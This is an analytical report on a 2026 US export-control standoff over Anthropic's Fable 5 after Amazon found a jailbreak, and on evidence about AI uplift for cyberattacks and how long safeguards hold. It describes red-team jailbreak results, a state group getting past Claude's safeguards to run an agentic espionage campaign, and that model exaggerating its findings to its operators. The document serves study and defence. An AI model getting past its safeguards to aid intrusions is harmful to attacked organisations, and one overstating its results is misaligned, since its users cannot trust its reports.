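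If the deadline really was 90 minutes, withdrawing Fable 5 was probably the only demand Amodei could have met. Anthropic later trained a classifier to block the technique, but didn't announce it until June 30. Amodei could still have taken the model down for a weekend while his staff investigated the finding. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause or a fix would have prevented the affair, and Lawfare also faults Anthropic for brushing the officials off. In hindsight, a weekend's pause would have harmed Anthropic much less than nearly three weeks offline. But Amodei had no assurance that officials would let the model return on Monday, and by his company's account they had not told him what was wrong with it.

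Anthropic says officials gave it verbal evidence, but they seem to have had more than that, since Axios's sources say Amazon shared a report with them. A White House official also told *Politico* that they had run the findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof", but did not say of what. The NSA may have confirmed that the technique worked, but Anthropic itself later accepted this. The disagreement was about whether the output was dangerous, and no official has said publicly that the NSA compared it with what other models could produce.

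*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". His description is hard to reconcile with an exploit demonstration that even Anthropic's small Haiku model could write. It makes more sense as a description of Mythos, the model behind the safeguards.

Anthropic objected more broadly to the standard, saying that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This assumes that every model has such jailbreaks, and Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts think so. But the administration was not proposing to treat every model alike. An official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government.

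Under that rule, a narrow jailbreak would halt only the most capable models. But two weeks later, the rule seemed to reach beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. As more companies reach the level of Mythos, the government's rule comes closer to what Anthropic warned about.

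Amazon's finding alone also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak. Officials may have included it because of what it shares with Fable 5, but they were also already worried about who was using it. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, which would mean it was not a neutral judge of Amazon's finding.

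Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, but could not establish which group or how. According to Nolan, Semafor also reported that the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Proof of such access would have justified export controls much better than the jailbreak did, but none has emerged. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 sessions for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched for earlier uses of this one, but its June 30 account does not mention a search.

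On June 12, an official gave Axios another reason for the controls, which had little to do with the jailbreak's severity. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The controls did last a few weeks, but Anthropic was working on its safeguards during the same period, so the timing does not show whether the government's preparations or Anthropic's safeguards mattered more.

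When Axios (2026) asked President Trump whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He also praised Amodei for responding quickly and responsibly. This praise does not fit well with his officials' complaints about a refusal, unless he meant Amodei's response in the days after the order.

More than 80 security professionals sided with Anthropic on Sunday, June 14, by signing the open letter organised by Alex Stamos, which asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. They included security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. Nvidia, one of about 200 firms with access to Mythos through Glasswing, had itself lost the tool. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". The administration, meanwhile, was calling Katie Moussouris, who had read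 Amazon's report for Anthropic, a "radical Democrat", though her politics have no bearing on whether she described the test correctly.

### How a licence requirement took the models offline

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. It required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. This was technically a licensing requirement rather than a ban. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

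Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce privately informs one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Using one against all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

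The order also applied to foreign persons inside the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco can count as an export to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but many of Anthropic's employees and customers do. Blocking access from abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and the order allowed no time to build one, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

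Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One was a regulation on technology that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, might use. The other was a power to put interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. *Harvard Law Review* finds the choice of regulation odd, because it concerns a short list of countries and the order applied to all countries. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so Amazon's finding seems to have prompted the order without being part of its stated legal basis.

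It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 from abroad is an export. Users send text to the model and receive text back, while its weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the servers. *Harvard Law Review* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could answer that a foreign company might train a copy of the model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a practice known as distillation. But people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, slowly and imperfectly, and the rule on deemed exports still exempts finished programs.

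Rozenshtein gives the government a better chance. He argues that the regulations' broad definition of technology might cover a single answer if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The legal case for a blanket ban would then depend on how well Fable 5's safeguards work. If they work, very little controlled information reaches foreign users and the ban is hard to justify, but if they fail, Commerce can defend it as a precaution. On this theory, the government needed to know how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, not just that it existed. *Harvard Law Review* replies that Lutnick's order named the models and did not mention particular answers.

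Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, put some of these questions to Lutnick in a June 18 letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard, and when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. Legion Legaltech, a company unconnected with the jailbreak, challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it.

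### Amazon's several roles

Amazon tested Fable 5 and advised the government about it, while also selling access to the model and owning part of the company that made it. Each of these roles affects how much weight Amazon's finding deserves.

Amazon sold Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it had an ordinary reason to look for weaknesses in the model. Its researchers may well have tested the version that customers received, though no public account identifies the version they used. Amazon also has a commercial reason to praise the new safeguards, because the shutdown disrupted its service and it now offers the repaired model. AWS says the safeguards let customers use Fable 5 without giving attackers "significant new security capabilities".

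Amazon's investment in Anthropic does not show how much the output could help an attacker, though people often take it as a sign that the warning must have been serious. Amazon plans to add up to $20 billion to what it has already put into Anthropic, GeekWire reports, and The Next Web puts Anthropic's commitment to spend on Amazon's cloud at $100 billion. People tend to believe a warning that goes against the interests of the person who gives it. That reasoning applies here only if Jassy expected the warning to harm Amazon's interests, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he foresaw export controls. Even if he did, his willingness to speak up would be evidence only that he was sincere.

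Amazon's reputation in security research is the best reason to take the finding seriously. Its staff had used Mythos through Glasswing and knew what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic accepted that Amazon's bypass worked, and Amazon's red team then helped improve Fable 5's protections. But Amazon has not published the test, so independent researchers cannot repeat it.

As an adviser to government, Amazon could get the finding to a cabinet secretary within hours. An unknown researcher with the same result would probably have had to send it to Anthropic and wait. Officials had good reason to listen to a company that runs so much of the country's computing, but Sacks's phrase "highly credible trusted partner" describes Amazon, and the technical content would have been the same from anyone. Bessent heard about the finding in a phone call with Amazon's chief executive, Jassy. Amazon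 keeps such conversations confidential, so outsiders cannot compare what Jassy told him with what the researchers wrote.

### Lifting the controls

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16, and press accounts at the time said officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. If that was the demand, the government must have later dropped it, since Anthropic still says no such safeguards exist.

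The first concession came on June 26, when Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to resume using Mythos 5, the model without the cyber safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the terms, which covered organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore no longer had to check users' nationality, only whether they belonged to a listed organisation. A list could not solve the nationality problem for Fable 5, because that model was open to the public.

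Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks, but Wingrove and Metz could not find out what the company had been required to do. They report that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei kept his distance from the talks. People familiar with the talks said this had reduced friction. On June 30 the government lifted the remaining controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

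### The new classifier and its cost

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic says Amazon's technique still gets past the classifier in fewer than 1% of cases, and that the model may then give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

An attacker who kept trying could still get past a 99% block rate. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, 100 independent attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one answer, unless Anthropic's monitoring stopped the attempts early. The block rate also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and an attacker who knew about the new classifier would try a different technique.

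Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led their secretary to act. But Anthropic does not say when CAISI reached this view and gives no test figures, so its summary does not show how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

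The improvement may make no practical difference to an attacker working on the kind of code Amazon's researchers used, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's replay. The classifier can reduce an attacker's uplift only on harder code, where Fable 5 would find something Opus 4.8 would miss.

Programmers will see more false alarms during routine coding, though Anthropic has not said how many. Attackers send so few of the requests that even a small increase could affect many more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose users make a million coding requests in a day, 100 of them from attackers trying Amazon's technique, and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 99 of the attackers' requests and interrupt about 5,000 harmless ones. Those 5,000 would still be answered, but by the weaker model.

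## Evidence on whether models make attackers more successful

Whether those interruptions are worthwhile depends on how much the blocked answers would have helped attackers, which researchers can't determine from a transcript of the answers. The most direct test would be to give the model to a randomly chosen half of a large group of real attackers, leave the rest with their usual tools, and compare the number of break-ins. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers instead run trials with volunteers on practice networks, work out which parts of an attack take the most resources, and study the attackers that companies have detected.

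### Trials with and without a model

Such trials are rare in cybersecurity. When the Frontier Model Forum listed public evaluations of AI cyber risk in February 2026, the only uplift studies on its list were Meta's, from 2024.

*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial Meta ran with 62 volunteers from its staff. Half were specialists in attacking systems, and half were technical employees without that background. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in without a language model, then an hour on a different break-in of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole break-in.

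Because everyone used the model second, the novices' gain could have come from an hour's practice. Some volunteers also had less time in the second hour because of meetings. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could have detected only a large effect, so it couldn't rule out a modest one, even for a model that is now long out of date.

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) avoided the ordering problem by randomly assigning 157 people to work with or without AI. The trial ran at RAND for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, and the AI group used chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants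 with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's estimates of uplift on complete attacks were not statistically significant.

A statistically insignificant difference does not mean the uplift was zero. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 30% succeeded without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 percentage points, which is compatible both with no help and with more than doubling the success rate.

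Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped with every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either. Comparing only those who finish can also hide some of the gain, because if AI helps weaker people finish, they lower the AI group's average speed.

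The chatbots also had their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Someone with a reliable jailbreak might have gained more than the trial measured.

RAND published these results on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later its researchers reported that newer models had made them out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models running in Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that runs commands by itself. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human operators did little except deal with stalled processes.

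This test used agents rather than a second group of people, and the targets had no defenders. In one case, an agent's task was easier because a different model had left progress behind on the target. But human participants had almost never completed the harder challenges in eight hours, even with chatbots, and a head start in one case can't explain a change that large. The result also changes the baseline for every later model, because attackers can already use an agent that does all this for $20.

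The newest trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), paired 40 participants by their experience in penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with the owner's permission. In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use the agent Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the other could not use any language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, and experts scored the security weaknesses that each person demonstrated.

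| Result | With the agent | Without any language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Participants who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher. If the agent made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about four times in 10,000. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 50-point gain in reaching the internal network has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 points if we ignore the pairing.

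Yu and colleagues chose the DeepSeek model partly because it seldom refused authorised work. They therefore measured the uplift from an agent that rarely refused, compared with having no language model. It is much easier to show uplift over that baseline than to show that Fable 5 provides uplift over GPT-5.5.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results also depend on who takes part and what resources they have. Volunteers who have only a day may give up on a problem that a criminal would work on for weeks. Testing systems without permission would be a serious fault in a hired professional, but it matters to a criminal only if it gets them noticed.

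### Which stages of an attack become cheaper

A trial can show that a model helped without showing where. Attack-chain analysis breaks an attack into stages and asks which ones hold attackers back. If the attack fails whenever any stage fails, and p₁ to pₙ are the chances of getting through each stage once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of overall success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A novice who must complete four stages of an attack, with a 90% chance of success at each of three and a 5% chance at the fourth, has a 3.6% chance overall. A model that makes one of the easy stages certain raises the overall chance to 4.1%, while one that raises the hard stage from 5% to 50% brings it to 36%. Time works the same way: halving a stage that takes a month saves more than eliminating one that takes a day.

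Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. They used a standard description of an attack in seven stages: scouting the target, preparing the attack, delivering it, exploiting a vulnerability, installing lasting access, controlling the machine remotely, and carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data. Their method has four steps:

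1. Collect typical attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff, and selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities.
2. Find the bottlenecks. For each stage, they considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge human attackers need, and how hard it is to repeat the stage against many targets.
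3. Test the model on those bottlenecks. With outside organisations, they wrote 50 new challenges, so that the model could not have seen the solutions in training.
4. Combine the results into an estimate of how much cheaper each type of attack becomes, giving more weight to the attacks and bottlenecks that matter most.

The paper tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, allowing it up to 30 commands per attempt. The model solved 12: both trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. (The paper also lists a 10% success rate for one hard challenge, which is inconsistent with none being solved.) The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got a command slightly wrong in a long sequence,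 or kept trying variants of a generic approach.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out a real attack or give much help with a serious one, and that AI at the time offered attackers speed and scale more than new abilities. The exploitation figure is now out of date, given Mythos 5's later results on ExploitBench. Their point that tests neglected some stages of an attack is less dated. Most public tests focused on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the model did best at hiding from defenders, which the researchers attributed partly to those tasks being shorter.

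The fourth step is the hardest to carry out. The published results are mainly success rates for the model working alone, and a 40% success rate does not measure how many hours an attacker would save. Measuring that would require timing people on the same tasks with and without the model. The 12,000 attempts are similarly limited because they show what attackers wanted from AI but not how often it worked.

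Testing an entire attack shows whether a model can connect the stages. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power used per attempt added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A tester with a small budget will therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker can get from the same model.

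Amazon's result looks small in such a chain because attackers already had easy ways to find and demonstrate flaws like those in its test, and the test did not cover the later stages.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Real targets have defenders, which the practice networks mostly lack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

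The attackers had got past Claude's safeguards and built a system that ran it as a group of agents. The agents scouted networks, exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The logs support this general picture because they contain thousands of requests, at times several per second, which is too fast for anyone to have typed them.

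The model exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims.

This is good evidence that a model can do most of the hands-on work in a real intrusion. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because the 80–90% is Claude's share of the work, not a comparison with the same group working without Claude. If the total amount of work stayed the same and staff time was the only limit, staff doing 10–20% of it could run five to ten times as many operations. But a model may try hundreds of things a skilled person would skip, so doing 90% of the activity does not necessarily save 90% of the labour.

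The handful of break-ins also has no baseline showing how many the group would have managed without the model. A well-funded state group might have broken into as many of the 30 organisations with its own staff, especially since this one relied mostly on open-source tools. Professionals ran the campaign and built the system around the model, so the case does not show whether less experienced groups can now carry out attacks like this, as Anthropic suggests they potentially can.

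A developer's logs are also incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. It could not see what the attackers did by hand on their own machines or whether they used other models, and it cannot study attackers it fails to detect. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If careful attackers are detected less often, even a sample that large would make misuse look less skilled than it is.

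It is also unclear how to rank the attackers that a developer does detect. Analysts often classify attackers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic found that counting techniques made the espionage group look less dangerous than it was, because the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent directing an attack. On its own risk score, Anthropic gave the group's campaign the maximum of 100. A score like this rates the attacker and the model together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

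Investigators would learn more by matching developers' logs with evidence from victims' networks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity elsewhere. Investigators could use it to check whether groups attack more targets, or succeed more often, after they start using a model, although any increase might have happened without the model.

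### Help for novices and speed for experts

RAND's 2025 trial suggested that novices gain more from AI than experienced people do, and a study of a narrower skill found a similar pattern. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out how two programs functioned without seeing the original source code. Each person had a language model's help with one program, chosen at random. This nearly doubled the novices' rate of understanding, to about the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the model's false answers sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities.

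By contrast, 120 AI-assisted teams had a higher completion rate than 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The organisers did not assign teams to use AI at random, so the AI-assisted and human-only teams may already have differed in skill and preparation.

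These results may be consistent if the value of expertise depends on whether the model can finish the task alone. In RAND's follow-up, the model could, so the user needed almost no skill. On the network that Yu and colleagues built, the agent working alone scored 76, well above the human-only average, but never got into the internal network, while most of the people who worked with it did. The people working with it intervened 1,131 times in total, nearly half the time to tell it what to do next. On a task like that, someone who can tell when the agent is going wrong benefits more from it. As models improve, they will finish more tasks alone, which will benefit novices.

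Speeding up experts could do more damage than helping novices succeed. For example, if 10,000 novices each attempt one attack and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, it adds 90 successful attacks. If 50 expert teams succeed 20% of the time and a model lets each team attempt 50 attacks a year instead of ten, it adds 400, and the experts probably choose more valuable targets. A trial that measured only success per attempt would find no uplift for the experts, because that rate hasn't changed.

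### Defenders' gains

Defenders use the same models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs using Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. If the work took a month, that is 7.5 to 15 times the usual rate. Some of the increase may have come from extra staff effort, since companies tend to search harder when trying a new tool.

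An attacker can start using a bug as soon as they find it, but a defender who finds the same bug protects no one until the software's maker has fixed it and customers have installed the fix. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, by the US think tank IAPS, suggests that the advantage may shift towards attackers until AI-based defences are widely used, and that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up.

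Safeguards can also slow defenders more than attackers if they block the wrong requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested models on 430 tasks involving known vulnerabilities, from analysing a flaw to writing a full exploit, and reported that leading models gave inconsistent help with defence. Two commercial models that complied with some unsafe requests were also poor at distinguishing low-risk requests for proofs of concept from high-risk ones.

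None of the trials described here tested attackers and defenders against each other. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which people defend the target and can respond to an attack. These would cost more, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill, but they could show whether a model that helps both sides makes break-ins more common.

### From evidence to company thresholds

AI companies have to decide how much protection a model needs without waiting for such tests. Most set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum identifies two common ones: significantly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an entire attack without human help. As of January 2026, the companies' wording differed a good deal.

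| Company | Main cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Materially helps a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automates a break-in at a well-protected company, or finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them |
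| Microsoft ("high" level) | Meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |

To apply a threshold, a company first describes how an attacker might use the model and identifies the bottlenecks in the attack. It then tests whether the model overcomes them significantly better than existing tools do. The Forum suggests testing whether the model can plan attacks, find unknown vulnerabilities, write complex malware, gain wider access inside a network, and attack a well-protected target without human help. No single test is likely to be decisive, so companies weigh several together. The Forum says it is still unclear what combination is enough.

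Amazon's framework says that uplift studies can measure how much a model helps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the framework for not setting a minimum uplift. Two evaluators could therefore accept the same 18-point gain and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would not have met Amazon's own threshold because it involved no new vulnerabilities in real software. Mythos 5's results on ExploitBench are more relevant because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without added safeguards.

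The thresholds mostly concern less skilled attackers. The Forum acknowledges that they generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most harm. Microsoft's top level is an exception because it includes helping experts develop new ways to attack well-protected targets. Most of the other thresholds would not clearly cover a model whose only effect was to let a state group run five times as many operations.

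Human trials are also too slow to guide a release on their own. RAND's trial took about eight months from the first participants to publication, and by then the models it tested were out of date. Several companies therefore also set lower thresholds, so that they start adding safeguards well before a model reaches the level they consider intolerable.

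## Tests of how long safeguards hold, by hours and cost

A company that puts safeguards on a model needs to know how strong they are. Testing only whether anyone can break them reveals little, because someone nearly always can. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of constant attack by skilled red-teamers, but doesn't expect them to be perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says OpenAI aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

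Testers also report how many hours, attempts or dollars a jailbreak took. A jailbreak that takes a professional team a week is beyond most novices, but not a state group like the one in the 2025 espionage campaign. A slow jailbreak also gives the developer more chances to notice the attempts and close the account.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an AI-assisted cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that the attacker's costs would rise exponentially if each turn needed its own jailbreak. That depends on whether the attacker can retry a blocked step. If an attack has 50 steps, each with a 90% chance of getting through, and any block forces the attacker to start again, only about 0.5% of attempts reach the end. If the attacker can retry just the blocked step, finishing all 50 steps takes about 56 tries on average. A test that doesn't allow such retries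 can therefore make safeguards look much stronger than they are.

### The tests of Fable 5 before its release

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
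| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |

Anthropic ran the two bounties with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests. Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from roughly 100,000 attempts in the public contest by June 5. That is 36 seconds per attempt, so much of the effort probably went into quick tries. An expert who spent 1,000 hours studying one system would learn far more about it. If the private contestants worked at the same pace, their 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 itself took only about 20 hours.

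The rules also made the safeguards harder to break. Contestants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Both narrow jailbreaks involved simpler, more dual-use tasks, and the contestants had to tailor their approach to each.

Anthropic's automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request. It had up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short cyber task, and it could rewind the conversation. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic does not regard the 5% as a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and dual-use. The drop from 57% to 5% is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger, because the attacker and its limits were the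 same each time.

Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit is the most serious result from the outside firms. The firm developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The model it used, Opus 4.8, is also not very good at the task. In Anthropic's own Firefox test, it produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. Some failed attempts on Opus 4.8, at least on the hardest tasks, may therefore be due to the model's limits rather than the safeguards.

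Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no answers to harmful single-turn cyber requests. UK AISI got such answers within a few hours. The results probably differ because developers train their classifiers on well-known jailbreaks, while UK AISI's staff devised a new one.

### What each side counts as universal

According to CNAS, UK AISI needed only hours to devise a jailbreak that worked on single questions, and within days its staff had extended it to agentic tasks lasting several turns. CNAS took this result from Anthropic's system card but left out that the extended jailbreak only sometimes got the model through several steps of malicious work with tools. UK AISI could not reliably get the model through a complete long task, and was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 came out. As CNAS reports it, the result seems to conflict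 with a bounty in which 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak.

The rest of the conflict comes from different definitions of "universal". CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests. UK AISI's single-turn jailbreak may well qualify, since it worked on questions about both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic reserves the word for a jailbreak that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks", and its test tasks include long ones in which the model must use tools. By that standard, UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak but had not found one.

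Anthropic's statement that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak is therefore accurate, but it does not rule out that someone got a broad range of forbidden answers out of Fable 5. Such answers could matter more to a skilled attacker, who might need only a hint about where a flaw is, than to a novice who needs the model to carry out the whole attack.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to last "several days", and whether they did also depends on the task. They failed within hours on single questions but held for the two or three days of testing on complete long tasks. UK AISI warns against comparing these times with its results on other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

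### UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. This was a more complete break than UK AISI achieved on Fable 5 before that model's release.

OpenAI responded with several updates to its safeguards. UK AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so its evaluation did not establish whether the updates stopped the jailbreak.

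The results on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released more widely in July, were similar. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before the launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

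UK AISI's testers had much help that a criminal would lack. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as the testers worked. This access helps testers find weaknesses before attackers do, but it makes the hours they took a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time. It tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of tasks that require a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none.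 OpenAI already knew about this jailbreak, so the last result gives much less reassurance about jailbreaks it has not seen.

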